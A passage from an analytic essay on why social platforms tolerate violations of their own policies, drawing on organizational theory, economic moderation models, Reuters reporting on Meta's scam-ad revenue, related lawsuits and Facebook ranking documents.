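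In the diabetes pill example, the advertising department has a revenue target and the safety team has a prevalence target. After a newspaper reports on false cures, executives might prioritise safety and lower the enforcement threshold. If revenue disappoints two quarters later and honest sellers are complaining about bans, the executives might raise the threshold again. Each decision looks reasonable at the time, but nobody weighs the revenue against the false cures. A fast-growing company can put off that comparison for years because it can afford to hire more moderators and advertising staff at the same time.

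Ethiraj and Levinthal suggest why firms might keep such an arrangement. They quote a 2002 review by Marshall Meyer, which found that firms commonly have 50 to 60 top-level performance measures. Because people are bad at combining so many measures into one score, Ethiraj and Levinthal treat each one as a separate requirement in their simulations. When simulated employees faced several weakly related goals, they reached a "performance freeze", in which they could no longer find changes that improved all of them. The freeze got worse when employees' decisions depended on one another.

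The more goals a change must help, the fewer changes are acceptable. If a change has a 50 percent chance of helping each goal, independently of the others, then half of all changes are acceptable with one goal, about 3 percent with five, and about 0.1 percent with ten.

In the simulations, the freeze ended when the organization focused on one goal, gave each department a different goal, or focused on one goal at a time and switched periodically. The last two strategies closely resemble what Cyert and March had described. Departments' narrow focus on their own goals may therefore be a drawback that firms accept to get anything done, and a platform could divide its goals this way without intending to evade its own policies.

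This defense is weaker when one of the goals is a prohibition. A firm can reasonably accept a smaller market share in return for lower costs, but if a policy says that false cures may not appear at all, extra watch time doesn't make up for them. Platforms can also avoid the freeze by letting guardrail metrics worsen slightly, but small changes can add up. If each of 20 launches raises views of false cures by 2 percent, and the margin allows that, every launch passes and the total increase is about 49 percent.

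### Rules that reassure outsiders

A company may also publish a policy for reasons that have little to do with carrying it out. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organizations adopt many of their policies, offices and procedures because society expects them to. A hospital or a bank that has the expected departments looks responsible and finds it easier to get support, whether or not those departments improve its work. But the rules are general, individual cases vary, and following the rules can be expensive. Organizations respond by decoupling, which means keeping a lasting gap between formal rules and daily practice.

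Meyer and Rowan describe how organizations maintain the gap between their rules and their practice. They delegate the work to professionals and don't supervise them closely. They keep their goals vague, turn inspections into ceremonies and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for instance, try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan write that checking whether practice matched the rules "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". A social network would be doing the same if it published a rule against false cures, opened a safety office and announced how many videos it removed, but never estimated how many people saw the ones it left up.

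In this theory, decoupling occurs mainly where outsiders have trouble judging the product. A buyer can inspect a car much more easily than a high-school education. Social networks are a mixture of the two. Advertisers can count their sales, so the advertising business has to perform, but hardly anyone outside the company can count the policy violations that users see. A company that tracked its ad revenue by the hour and its compliance with its own policies only loosely would fit the theory.

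None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence people show in a decoupled organization is "in no way fraudulent", since employees assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith and often work hard to make things turn out well. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) similarly found, from 169 interviews with company executives, that decoupling can arise unintentionally as firms try to learn what to do under inconsistent and rapidly changing pressures. Large platforms face such pressures, since regulators want fewer scams, some politicians want less censorship, and small businesses want their accounts back. A gap between policy and practice is therefore weak evidence that the policy was adopted only for show.

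Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, goes further and argues that organizations can benefit from the gap. An organization that faces incompatible demands can meet one with talk, another with decisions and a third with what it produces. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy. In one example, voters in a Swedish town wanted many new buildings, but the council could afford only one. Before an election, leading politicians put a school at the top of a list of 44 projects and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they moved it to second from last. The council's next formal decision, the budget, included four other projects, and the town built only one of them, a new town hall.

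Individuals can remain consistent in an organization like this. At a social network, policy staff may sincerely tell a parliamentary committee that the company forbids false cures while sales staff just as sincerely help advertisers reach people with diabetes. Brunsson describes how an organization can keep talk and action apart by assigning them to different units, periods or issues, or by behaving differently towards different audiences.

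Meyer and Rowan attribute the gap to rules that are hard to follow. Brunsson adds that talk in one direction can make it easier to act in the opposite direction. Socialist governments, for example, often seem to find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency*, a more recent essay, uses the term "reverse coupling" for actions that counteract ambitious official talk and so compensate for it. In our example, the company would announce a stricter policy on medical claims and then loosen enforcement, with the announcement providing cover. Outsiders could look for that pattern by comparing the dates of policy announcements with the dates of changes in enforcement.

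Brunsson's 1986 article draws on studies of Swedish municipalities, and it is unclear how far its argument applies to companies. His later book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), also draws on interviews with managers of many organizations. Brunsson notes that a business can look for customers with compatible demands, which a town can't do with its voters. A platform that serves most of the world has little room to be selective, so it may be more like a town than an ordinary firm. Published promises can eventually narrow the gap between what a company says and what it does, because employees and critics can hold the company to them.

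### How much harmful content an ad-funded platform keeps

Economists who model content moderation usually start from the opposite assumption. They treat the platform as a single decision-maker that knows how much harmful content it has and keeps the most profitable amount. In the model by Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, one platform is free to users and charges advertisers. It hosts safe content and "unsafe" content, which is not clearly illegal but could embarrass an advertiser whose ad appears on the platform. The platform sets its price for advertising, p, and its level of moderation, m, from 0 (remove nothing) to 1 (remove everything unsafe). The model has three main equations:

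platform's profit = a × p − C(m)

user's benefit = u + φ × θ(m) − γ × a

advertiser's benefit = r × n − λ × θ(m) − p

The number of advertisers is a, and the number of users is n. Moderation at strictness m costs C(m), which rises faster and faster as m increases, and leaves θ(m) units of unsafe content. Users get a benefit u from safe content, and each ad annoys them by γ. The parameter φ is positive if users enjoy unsafe content and negative if they dislike it. An advertiser earns r for every user on the platform and loses λ in reputation for each unit of unsafe content.

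Stricter moderation better protects advertisers' reputations but drives away users who like unsafe content. Suppose a network has 10 million users, and 1 million of them would leave if it removed posts promoting false cures. A bank earns $1,000 from advertising to each million users, so it would pay at most $9,000 to advertise if the network removed the posts, and at most $10,000 minus the harm to its reputation if they stayed. If the bank puts that harm at less than $1,000, the network can charge more by keeping the posts, and it also saves the cost of removing them. Madio and Quinn find that a platform may choose not to moderate at all if users like unsafe content enough and advertisers lose little by being associated with it.

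If users dislike unsafe content, moderation attracts both users and advertisers. Even then, Madio and Quinn find that the platform may remove less than would be best for society. The extra advertisers who arrive bring more ads, which annoy users and can cancel out the benefit of a safer platform. The platform can also remove too much, typically when users hardly care about unsafe content but advertisers have a lot to lose. (This standard of what is best for society leaves out any pleasure that users take in unsafe content.)

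In the model, platforms moderate more as the danger to advertisers' reputations grows, provided moderation is cheap. If it is expensive, moderation rises at first and then falls, because the platform can't remove content fast enough to offset the damage to advertisers. Some obvious remedies can also reduce moderation. A tax on advertising revenue does so because the platform keeps less of the revenue that moderation brings in, and stronger competition for users tends to make platforms more lenient.

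A platform's source of revenue also affects its moderation. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), whose model Madio and Quinn summarize, compare advertising with subscriptions when users differ in their tastes. In their model, platforms funded by advertising end up with more extreme content than those funded by subscriptions among platforms that find it worthwhile to moderate, but less extreme content among those that don't moderate. In a model by Jiménez Durán (2022), a platform removes toxic content only to the extent that doing so raises its advertising revenue. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) describe a similar trade-off, in which showing less toxic content reduces the viewing time a platform can sell to advertisers.

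Advertisers do sometimes impose the losses that these models assume. Several large brands left YouTube in what became known as the "Adpocalypse", and YouTube responded with stricter moderation. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, the media buyer GroupM classified it as a "high-risk platform", and some luxury brands paused their advertising or left.

The models fit paid violations less well. In Madio and Quinn's model, the people who post unsafe material pay the platform nothing, and any item the platform flags is permanently removed. The seller of diabetes pills is an advertiser, so the platform would lose a customer by enforcing its rule. The seller can also come back under another name. Honest advertisers may never learn that they share a feed with the seller, and would then have no reason to demand a lower price.

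### Five rival explanations

Companies generally attribute violations to the volume of posts, the ingenuity of rule-breakers, and the harm that stricter enforcement would do to innocent users. Some of this is hard to dispute. Madio and Quinn quote Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which said in 2023 that hiring more moderators may bring diminishing benefits because the extra ones deal with less harmful content.

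The theories above suggest four possible explanations. In a proxy accident, the company rewards its software or staff for the wrong thing and doesn't realize the consequences. When responsibility is fragmented, somebody knows about the problem but can't make the relevant department act. In a knowing trade-off, people with the power to fix the problem compare the harm with the cost of fixing it and decide to leave it. Finally, the company may have written its policy for outsiders and never given its staff the means to enforce it.

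More than one of these explanations can apply to the same company, and one can turn into another. Suppose a ranking change accidentally promotes false cures. An analyst discovers this and tells the head of the ranking team, who can't alter the advertising system that also shows these cures. So far this is an accident followed by fragmented responsibility. If the chief executive then sees the analyst's figures and decides that a fix would reduce watch time too much, it becomes a knowing trade-off. Which explanation applies therefore depends heavily on who saw a document and when.

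Missing records are hard to interpret. A company that never measured how often users viewed false cures may not have thought to do so, or it may have preferred not to know, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. If a company began measuring and then stopped when the numbers looked bad, that is stronger evidence that it preferred not to know.

Evidence about money can also mislead. A company that demands more certainty before banning a large advertiser than a small one may be protecting revenue. But a wrongful ban may also do more damage to a business with many employees and customers, so some difference in the standard is consistent with the companies' own explanation. It becomes much more likely that a company is knowingly trading enforcement for revenue if its records include a revenue guardrail, which limits how much revenue a safety measure may cost, because that limit restricts enforcement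 even when the company is certain that an advertiser is breaking the rules.

The table lists what one would expect to find if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | The company's records | The company's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy accident | No estimate of the harm before launch; surprise when staff discover it | Fixes the problem soon after discovery, even at some cost in revenue |
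| Fragmented responsibility | Warnings from one team that another team never received or was free to ignore; no clear owner | Blocks an item on one surface and promotes it on another, even where little money is at stake; improves once one manager is in charge of both |
| Knowing trade-off | Estimates of harm alongside estimates of lost revenue or growth; revenue guardrails; approval by senior managers | Enforces less where violations earn more; tightens up when fines or advertiser boycotts become likely |
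| Policy written for outsiders | Careful plans for announcements, but little staff, money or measurement for enforcement | Enforces where journalists and regulators look; relaxes when their attention moves on |
| Companies' own account | Error rates and appeals data behind each threshold; sustained spending on detection; no revenue guardrail | Makes mistakes in both directions; removes obvious violations quickly, whatever they earn, and misses mainly new or disguised ones |

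## Internal documents on advertising: Meta's revenue from prohibited ads

Internal documents may show whether a company knowingly trades enforcement for revenue, but outsiders rarely get to read them. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about prohibited ads. Staff in Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions had written them over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes honored the two reporters for this work and host the articles on their website. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone responded to many of the claims and said the documents were selective and gave a distorted picture of how Meta deals with fraud.

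### What Meta earned

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1 percent of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta calls income from ads that break its rules "violating revenue". The term covers ads for scams, illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products.

Staff also tracked "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud. In December 2024, they estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion of these ads a day. Another document put the revenue from them at about $7 billion a year. These figures imply that Meta earned only about $1.30 per thousand showings, so the large total came from the volume of ads. Neither figure includes what Meta calls organic scams, such as fake dating profiles, which cost nothing to post. Staff estimated that there were 22 billion organic scam attempts a day.

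Stone called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure but declined to provide it. According to *It's official*, an article in the digital deception publication Indicator, Meta would still be earning billions a year from scam ads even if its objection were correct. If half the ads in the estimate were legitimate, for example, the other half would have brought in about $8 billion.

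The estimate may also miss some fraud. Police in Singapore once gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at users there, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke the company's policies. According to a staff presentation, the rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A company could therefore enforce its written policies perfectly and still run such ads.

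Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Reports may have fallen because there were fewer scams or because users stopped reporting them. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, so they don't refute Stone's figure. The prevalence of scams would be a better measure, but Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publishes it.

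### Bans, strikes and penalty bids

According to Reuters, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software is at least 95 percent certain of fraud. Among repeat offenders, a small advertiser could stay until Meta had flagged it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. Some big spenders, known internally as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

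These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a big account may run hundreds of ads for every one from a small business, so 500 strikes could be a smaller share of its ads. But Meta could hardly have doubted that an account with 500 strikes broke its rules.

In 2024, Meta introduced penalty bids, which charged higher prices to suspected scam advertisers who fell below the 95 percent threshold. Staff called the system a centerpiece of the company's efforts against scams. It was meant to reduce both the suspects' profits and their audiences. The financial effect on Meta was mixed because the higher prices made up for some of the lost ad sales.

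Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If so, the penalty was not a way to make extra money from fraud, though some critics have implied that it was. It did let Meta keep part of the income that a ban would have ended.

Meta also used the penalty on at least one advertiser that it had already caught. In 2024 it found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology broke its rules against deceptive practices. The firm was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, and Meta charged it more instead of banning it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the firm. Reuters looked for the firm's listed address, in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, and found that it did not exist.

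Some employees tried to embarrass the company into acting. One began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints. Reuters checked five accounts from one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them.

### The guardrail, the targets and the expected fines

In 2022, Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. Layoffs then removed everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. (Stone said that Meta had since substantially expanded the number of staff working on scam ads.)

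By October 2024, executives had presented Mark Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach, which would focus on countries where Meta feared imminent regulation. After the meeting, they decided to cut the share of Meta's revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027.

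According to a February 2025 document, a revenue guardrail barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue in the first half of the year. Reuters calculates this limit at about $135 million out of $90 billion. "Let's be cautious," the team's manager wrote, adding that the limit also covered harmless ads the team blocked by mistake. Each mistaken block therefore left less room under the limit for removing scams, which gave the team a reason to act only on near-certain cases.

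How strict this limit was depends on how Meta counted costs, because when it removes a scam ad, another advertiser usually takes the slot and pays for it. If legitimate ads replaced 90 percent of the lost income, the $135 million limit would allow the removal of $1.35 billion in scam ads. If they replaced none of it, the team could remove only $135 million, or about 1.5 percent of the violating revenue Meta would earn in six months at the 2024 rate. That would be hard to reconcile with Meta's 2025 target, which required violating revenue to fall by 2.8 percent of total revenue, almost 19 times the limit.

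Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's phrase "specific revenue guardrails" suggests that the team treated it as a hard limit, but Reuters does not describe a case in which anyone rejected a measure for exceeding it.

Meta's staff also compared scam revenue with the fines they expected, which were up to $1 billion. A November 2024 document noted that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was the company's policy.

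### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise there to foreigners. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these advertisers in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. It sells most of the ads through 11 large agencies, which share their accounts with smaller ones, so Meta often doesn't know who the advertiser is.

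The large agencies also get what Meta calls "mistake prevention". When software flags one of their ads, the ad stays up until a human reviews it. That review can take days or never happen. The system may spare honest firms from wrongful removals, but staff wrote that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

In 2023, Meta stopped verifying new Chinese agencies because of the harm they were causing. By 2024 it calculated that about 19 percent of its revenue from China, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In April 2024, staff warned safety leaders that they needed "significant investment to reduce growing harm". Meta created a dedicated anti-fraud team, and in the second half of the year the share fell from 19 to 9 percent.

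According to a late 2024 document, Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". It later disbanded the team, shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests, and resumed verifying new agencies to "unlock" revenue. Lazarus (2025) reports in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* that Meta readmitted 4,000 agencies. They brought in advertising worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's rules. Meta again stopped verifying new agencies in late 2024.

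In February 2025, managers dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" that came from China. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16 percent of Chinese revenue.

According to a document from May 2025, Meta staff had found 800 accounts that ran $28 million worth of prohibited ads in a single month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts under the agencies' protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". At $28 million a month, these accounts would have brought in $168 million over six months, more than the guardrail allowed in total.

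Staff proposed closing a small group of the accounts, which produced $2.8 million of the prohibited ads each month. They first wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object. Stone said that the numbers in this document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Stone also described the pivot differently, saying that Meta had always meant the China team to be temporary. He said Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told teams to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Lazarus reports that Stone also said the teams doubled their target for reducing fraud. Stone said Meta dropped the goal of parity to concentrate on the most dangerous scams worldwide.

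Reuters couldn't establish what Zuckerberg said. Closing the team may not have caused the rise from 9 to 16 percent, since scammers may have found new methods in those months. But Meta had halved the problem in about six months once it assigned a team to it, which shows that the volume and ingenuity of the fraud had not been what kept Meta from reducing it.

### The "playbook" for regulators

The last article in the series, from December 31, 2025, is about how Meta dealt with governments that wanted stricter rules. Many of them favored universal verification, which requires every advertiser to pass an identity check before its ads can run. Google began introducing this in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers.

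Meta's staff wrote that checking advertisers' identities was "commonly understood to be effective", and that the company could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8 percent of its total revenue because some advertisers would fail or avoid the check. Meta chose a "reactive only" stance and accepted universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone replied that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that advertisers Meta considered verified now supplied 70 percent of its revenue, up from 55 percent in 2024.

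The documents set out a "general global playbook" for slowing the spread of such laws. Under the playbook, about a year before an expected regulation, Meta would tell the regulator that it will create a voluntary scheme, then ask for time to let it work. After six months, Meta would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers, which would gain it more time. If the government made verification mandatory anyway, Meta would negotiate for an extension.

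The playbook also covered the Ad Library, a public, searchable database of ads on Meta's platforms. In 2024, staff realized that Japanese regulators were using it to test how well Meta was tackling scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They aimed to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within months, staff went four days without finding any, and a prominent Japanese legislator publicly noted the improvement. Japan did not impose the rules Meta had feared.

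Stone said it was "disingenuous" to call this misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He added that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't follow if staff choose which ads to remove by copying regulators' searches. Goodhart's law would apply again, with the search results as the proxy. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual keywords find 100 of them. Once Meta deletes those 100, the regulators find none, but 900 scam ads are still running.

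Taiwan was stricter and told Meta that it would fine the company $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that these fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company hurried to comply. The Taiwanese government credits its tighter regulations with a 96 percent drop in investment scam ads, though it also built its own system for scanning ads. In Meta's tests in Taiwan and other places with mandatory verification, scam ads immediately fell by up to 29 percent.

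Many scammers aim a campaign at several countries, and those tests also revealed that when verification blocked their ads in Taiwan, Meta's delivery system showed the ads more often elsewhere. A March 2025 document noted that the revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move with it. No one had to plan this, because the system had one fewer market for the ads and no instruction to treat an advertiser who avoided an identity check in Taiwan as suspect in Brazil.

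Staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams elsewhere unless Meta enforced it globally. The company planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. According to one document, leadership had changed its mind, but the document didn't give a reason.

### Which explanation fits best

Some of these problems may have begun as proxy accidents. The documents describe a personalization loop in which people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them. The rerouting of Taiwanese ads also seems to have been accidental. But staff had discovered both effects by 2025, and a company should fix an accident promptly once someone notices it.

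Responsibility was partly divided. Safety staff thought they needed approval from colleagues who worked on growth, and agencies' accounts had a separate review process. This division is a weaker explanation for the decisions of late 2024, because executives set the targets after presenting their plan to Zuckerberg, who as chief executive had authority over both safety and revenue.

The documents best fit a knowing trade-off between enforcement and revenue. They contain estimates of prohibited advertising and of the cost of removing it, a revenue guardrail, and evidence of senior approval. Meta also acted fastest where fines threatened to exceed its profits. The table compares the main sums with Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The China figure is a rough calculation that applies the ten-point fall to a full year's sales, and the guardrail's share is of revenue in the first half of 2025.

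| Item | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Projected violating revenue, 2024 | about $16 billion a year | 10.1% |
| Possible loss of revenue from universal verification | up to $7.9 billion a year | 4.8% |
| Higher-risk scam ads | about $7 billion a year | 4.3% |
| Cost of introducing universal verification | about $2 billion | 1.2% |
| Prohibited ads removed in the China crackdown | about $1.8 billion a year | 1.1% |
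| Expected fines | up to $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Revenue guardrail | $135 million in six months | 0.15% |

The idea that Meta wrote its policy for outsiders explains only part of what the company did. It fits the search-result cleanup in Japan, because staff concentrated on the places where regulators looked. But Meta also gave its China team the means to enforce the rules for a while, and it set internal targets that it had no need to publish.

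Some evidence supports Meta's explanation. Staff worried about blocking harmless ads, and consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business found an industry that specialized in evading its controls. But these problems would mainly explain why Meta missed disguised or unfamiliar scams, and Beijing Tengze and the accounts with hundreds of strikes were neither. Defending the 95 percent threshold would also require data on how often Meta bans innocent advertisers, which Stone's published replies don't include.

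Reuters quotes and summarizes the leaked documents, so readers can't see what surrounded a quoted line or which documents the reporters never received. An employee's memo may describe a proposal that nobody adopted. Stone said he couldn't determine whether Zuckerberg had been briefed on rerouted ads. The documents date from mid-2025 or earlier, too early to show whether Meta met its 7.3 percent target.

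The documents also don't establish that Meta is worse than its rivals. In April 2025, Meta's staff reviewed online communities of fraudsters and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, but the document didn't explain why. Documents like these exist only because Meta measured the problem, and a company that never estimated its revenue from prohibited ads would have no such estimates to leak.

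### The lawsuits

Courts can force a company to hand over fuller records, and several plaintiffs are now suing Meta over scam ads. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta is sued by U.S. Virgin Islands over ads for scams* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America, a watchdog group, sued in April 2026. It accuses Meta of misleading users in Washington, DC, about how safe its platforms are, according to Lennett's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (2026).

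Rhode Island sued Meta on October 22, 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, the state alleges that Meta knowingly exposed vulnerable users to fraud, that its AI tools sometimes helped scammers, and that it charged some suspected scammers more instead of blocking them. One ad cited in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads, and a monitor to oversee the company.

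These complaints draw on the Reuters articles, so they don't independently confirm the reporting, and they can introduce errors. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), an announcement from one of the county's law firms, says that Meta earns an estimated $7 billion a year in "violating revenue". In the Reuters articles, $7 billion is the revenue from higher-risk scam ads alone, and violating revenue is the broader category that Meta projected at $16 billion.

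MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that three users victimized by cryptocurrency scams also filed a proposed class action in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that Meta actively helped create and target the ads. As of October 4, no court had certified a class that would let other victims join, according to Levine's *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (2026).

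Meta's main defense in such cases is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. The protection doesn't cover material that the service helped to create. On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, applied this distinction to two cases about fraudulent stock ads and reached opposite results.

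In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had written some of the false text and produced images for the ads. Judge Seeborg ruled that, if the allegations were true, Section 230 would not protect Meta. Meta also argued that it hadn't known what the ads contained because software had reviewed them. Seeborg rejected that argument because Meta had chosen to use the software. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

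In *Suddeth v. Meta*, two financial advisers alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified ads that used their likenesses. Judge Seeborg dismissed the complaint because the scammers alone had created the false content and Meta's tools for spreading it were neutral. Under the reasoning of this ruling and the earlier one, a company risks liability when its optimizer writes a scam ad, but not when it only finds the people most likely to click on one. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, covers both rulings.

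The investors' victory lasted only until June, when Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal law that bars certain state-law claims about securities fraud. In July, another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. The dismissals did not settle whether Meta had helped to write the ads. Goldman considers the rulings against Section 230 protection outliers, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

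One court has made a finding against Meta, though it concerns evidence and not liability for fraud. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest is suing Meta over cryptocurrency ads that used his likeness. In August 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts found that the company could have preserved data on the final appearance of those ads "but chose not to do so". Jurors will have to treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools helped create the ad, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026).

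In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Facebook users who lost money to fraudulent sellers sued Meta. The case raises the question of whether a stated policy is a promise. Meta says in its terms that it will "take appropriate action" against harmful conduct, and in its published standards that it will remove content that defrauds people. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals held that Section 230 did not bar the users' claim for breach of contract but did bar their other claims.

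Judges have since disagreed about what Meta's terms promise. In September 2025, the trial judge in *Calise* let the contract claim proceed, finding it plausible that Meta broke its promise if, as the users allege, it courted scam advertisers and told employees to ignore known scam accounts. *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions* (2025), also on Goldman's blog, criticizes the decision. In *Bouck*, Seeborg read the terms as imposing duties on users but stating only aspirations for Meta. The question is now before the appeals court, where Meta argued in September 2026 that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

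## Internal documents on ranking: Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

An ordinary post brings a company attention but, unlike an ad, no direct payment, so internal documents about ranking are mostly about engagement and rarely state the cost of a fix in dollars. Many of the Facebook documents come from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who gave a large collection to Congress in 2021. Lawsuits have since added exhibits and sworn testimony, especially about Instagram.

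### Facebook's group recommendations

In 2016, Facebook researcher Monica Lee studied large political groups in Germany and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Lee reported in a presentation that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made the finding public in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Other employees told them that the problem wasn't unique to Germany.

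The figure means that of every 100 people who joined an extremist group, 64 came through a recommendation, not that 64 percent of Facebook's recommendations led to such groups. To tell whether the software favored extremist groups, we would need the same figure for ordinary ones, which the article doesn't give. If 64 percent of people who joined gardening groups also came through recommendations, the software may have promoted groups of every kind. Lee's conclusion that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" could still be correct if many of the people who joined extremist groups would not have found them by themselves.

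The groups contained racist posts, conspiracy theories and pro-Russian posts. Some of the racist posts probably broke Facebook's hate speech rules, but Facebook allowed most conspiracy theories and pro-Russian opinions at the time. The finding therefore covers both prohibited posts and posts that were unwelcome but allowed.

Senior executives knew about the wider problem. In 2017 and 2018 the chief product officer, Chris Cox, championed a task force called Common Ground that looked for ways to make Facebook less divisive. The task force warned that some of its own proposals were "antigrowth" because they might reduce engagement.

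Any significant ranking change meant to reduce harm also needed approval from the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. Employees nicknamed this process "Eat Your Veggies". Facebook's staff had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even demoting clickbait reduced the reach of conservative posts more. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected to several proposals, partly because of such effects. He told the Journal that he had wanted more rigor in how the company assessed changes. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, said it arose from a reasonable concern that engineers would let their politics influence the platform.

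One proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have reduced the spread of posts that hyperactive users favored. Under Facebook's metrics, someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also unusually partisan, and some were active for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. According to people familiar with the discussion, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared many posts to sell cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides and approved the change with its weight cut by 80 percent.

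After the Journal's article, Facebook said it had fixed the problem with group recommendations. But in August 2020, an internal presentation described hyperpartisan American groups that were using Facebook's tools to grow, according to a later Journal report quoted by Election Law Blog. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, later said in an interview transcribed by Media Matters that the company had permanently stopped recommending civic and political groups. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would again recommend more political content to people who seemed to want it, though the announcement covered posts, not groups.

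### "Meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook made one of its largest ranking changes. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed would prioritize posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, because research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for their well-being.

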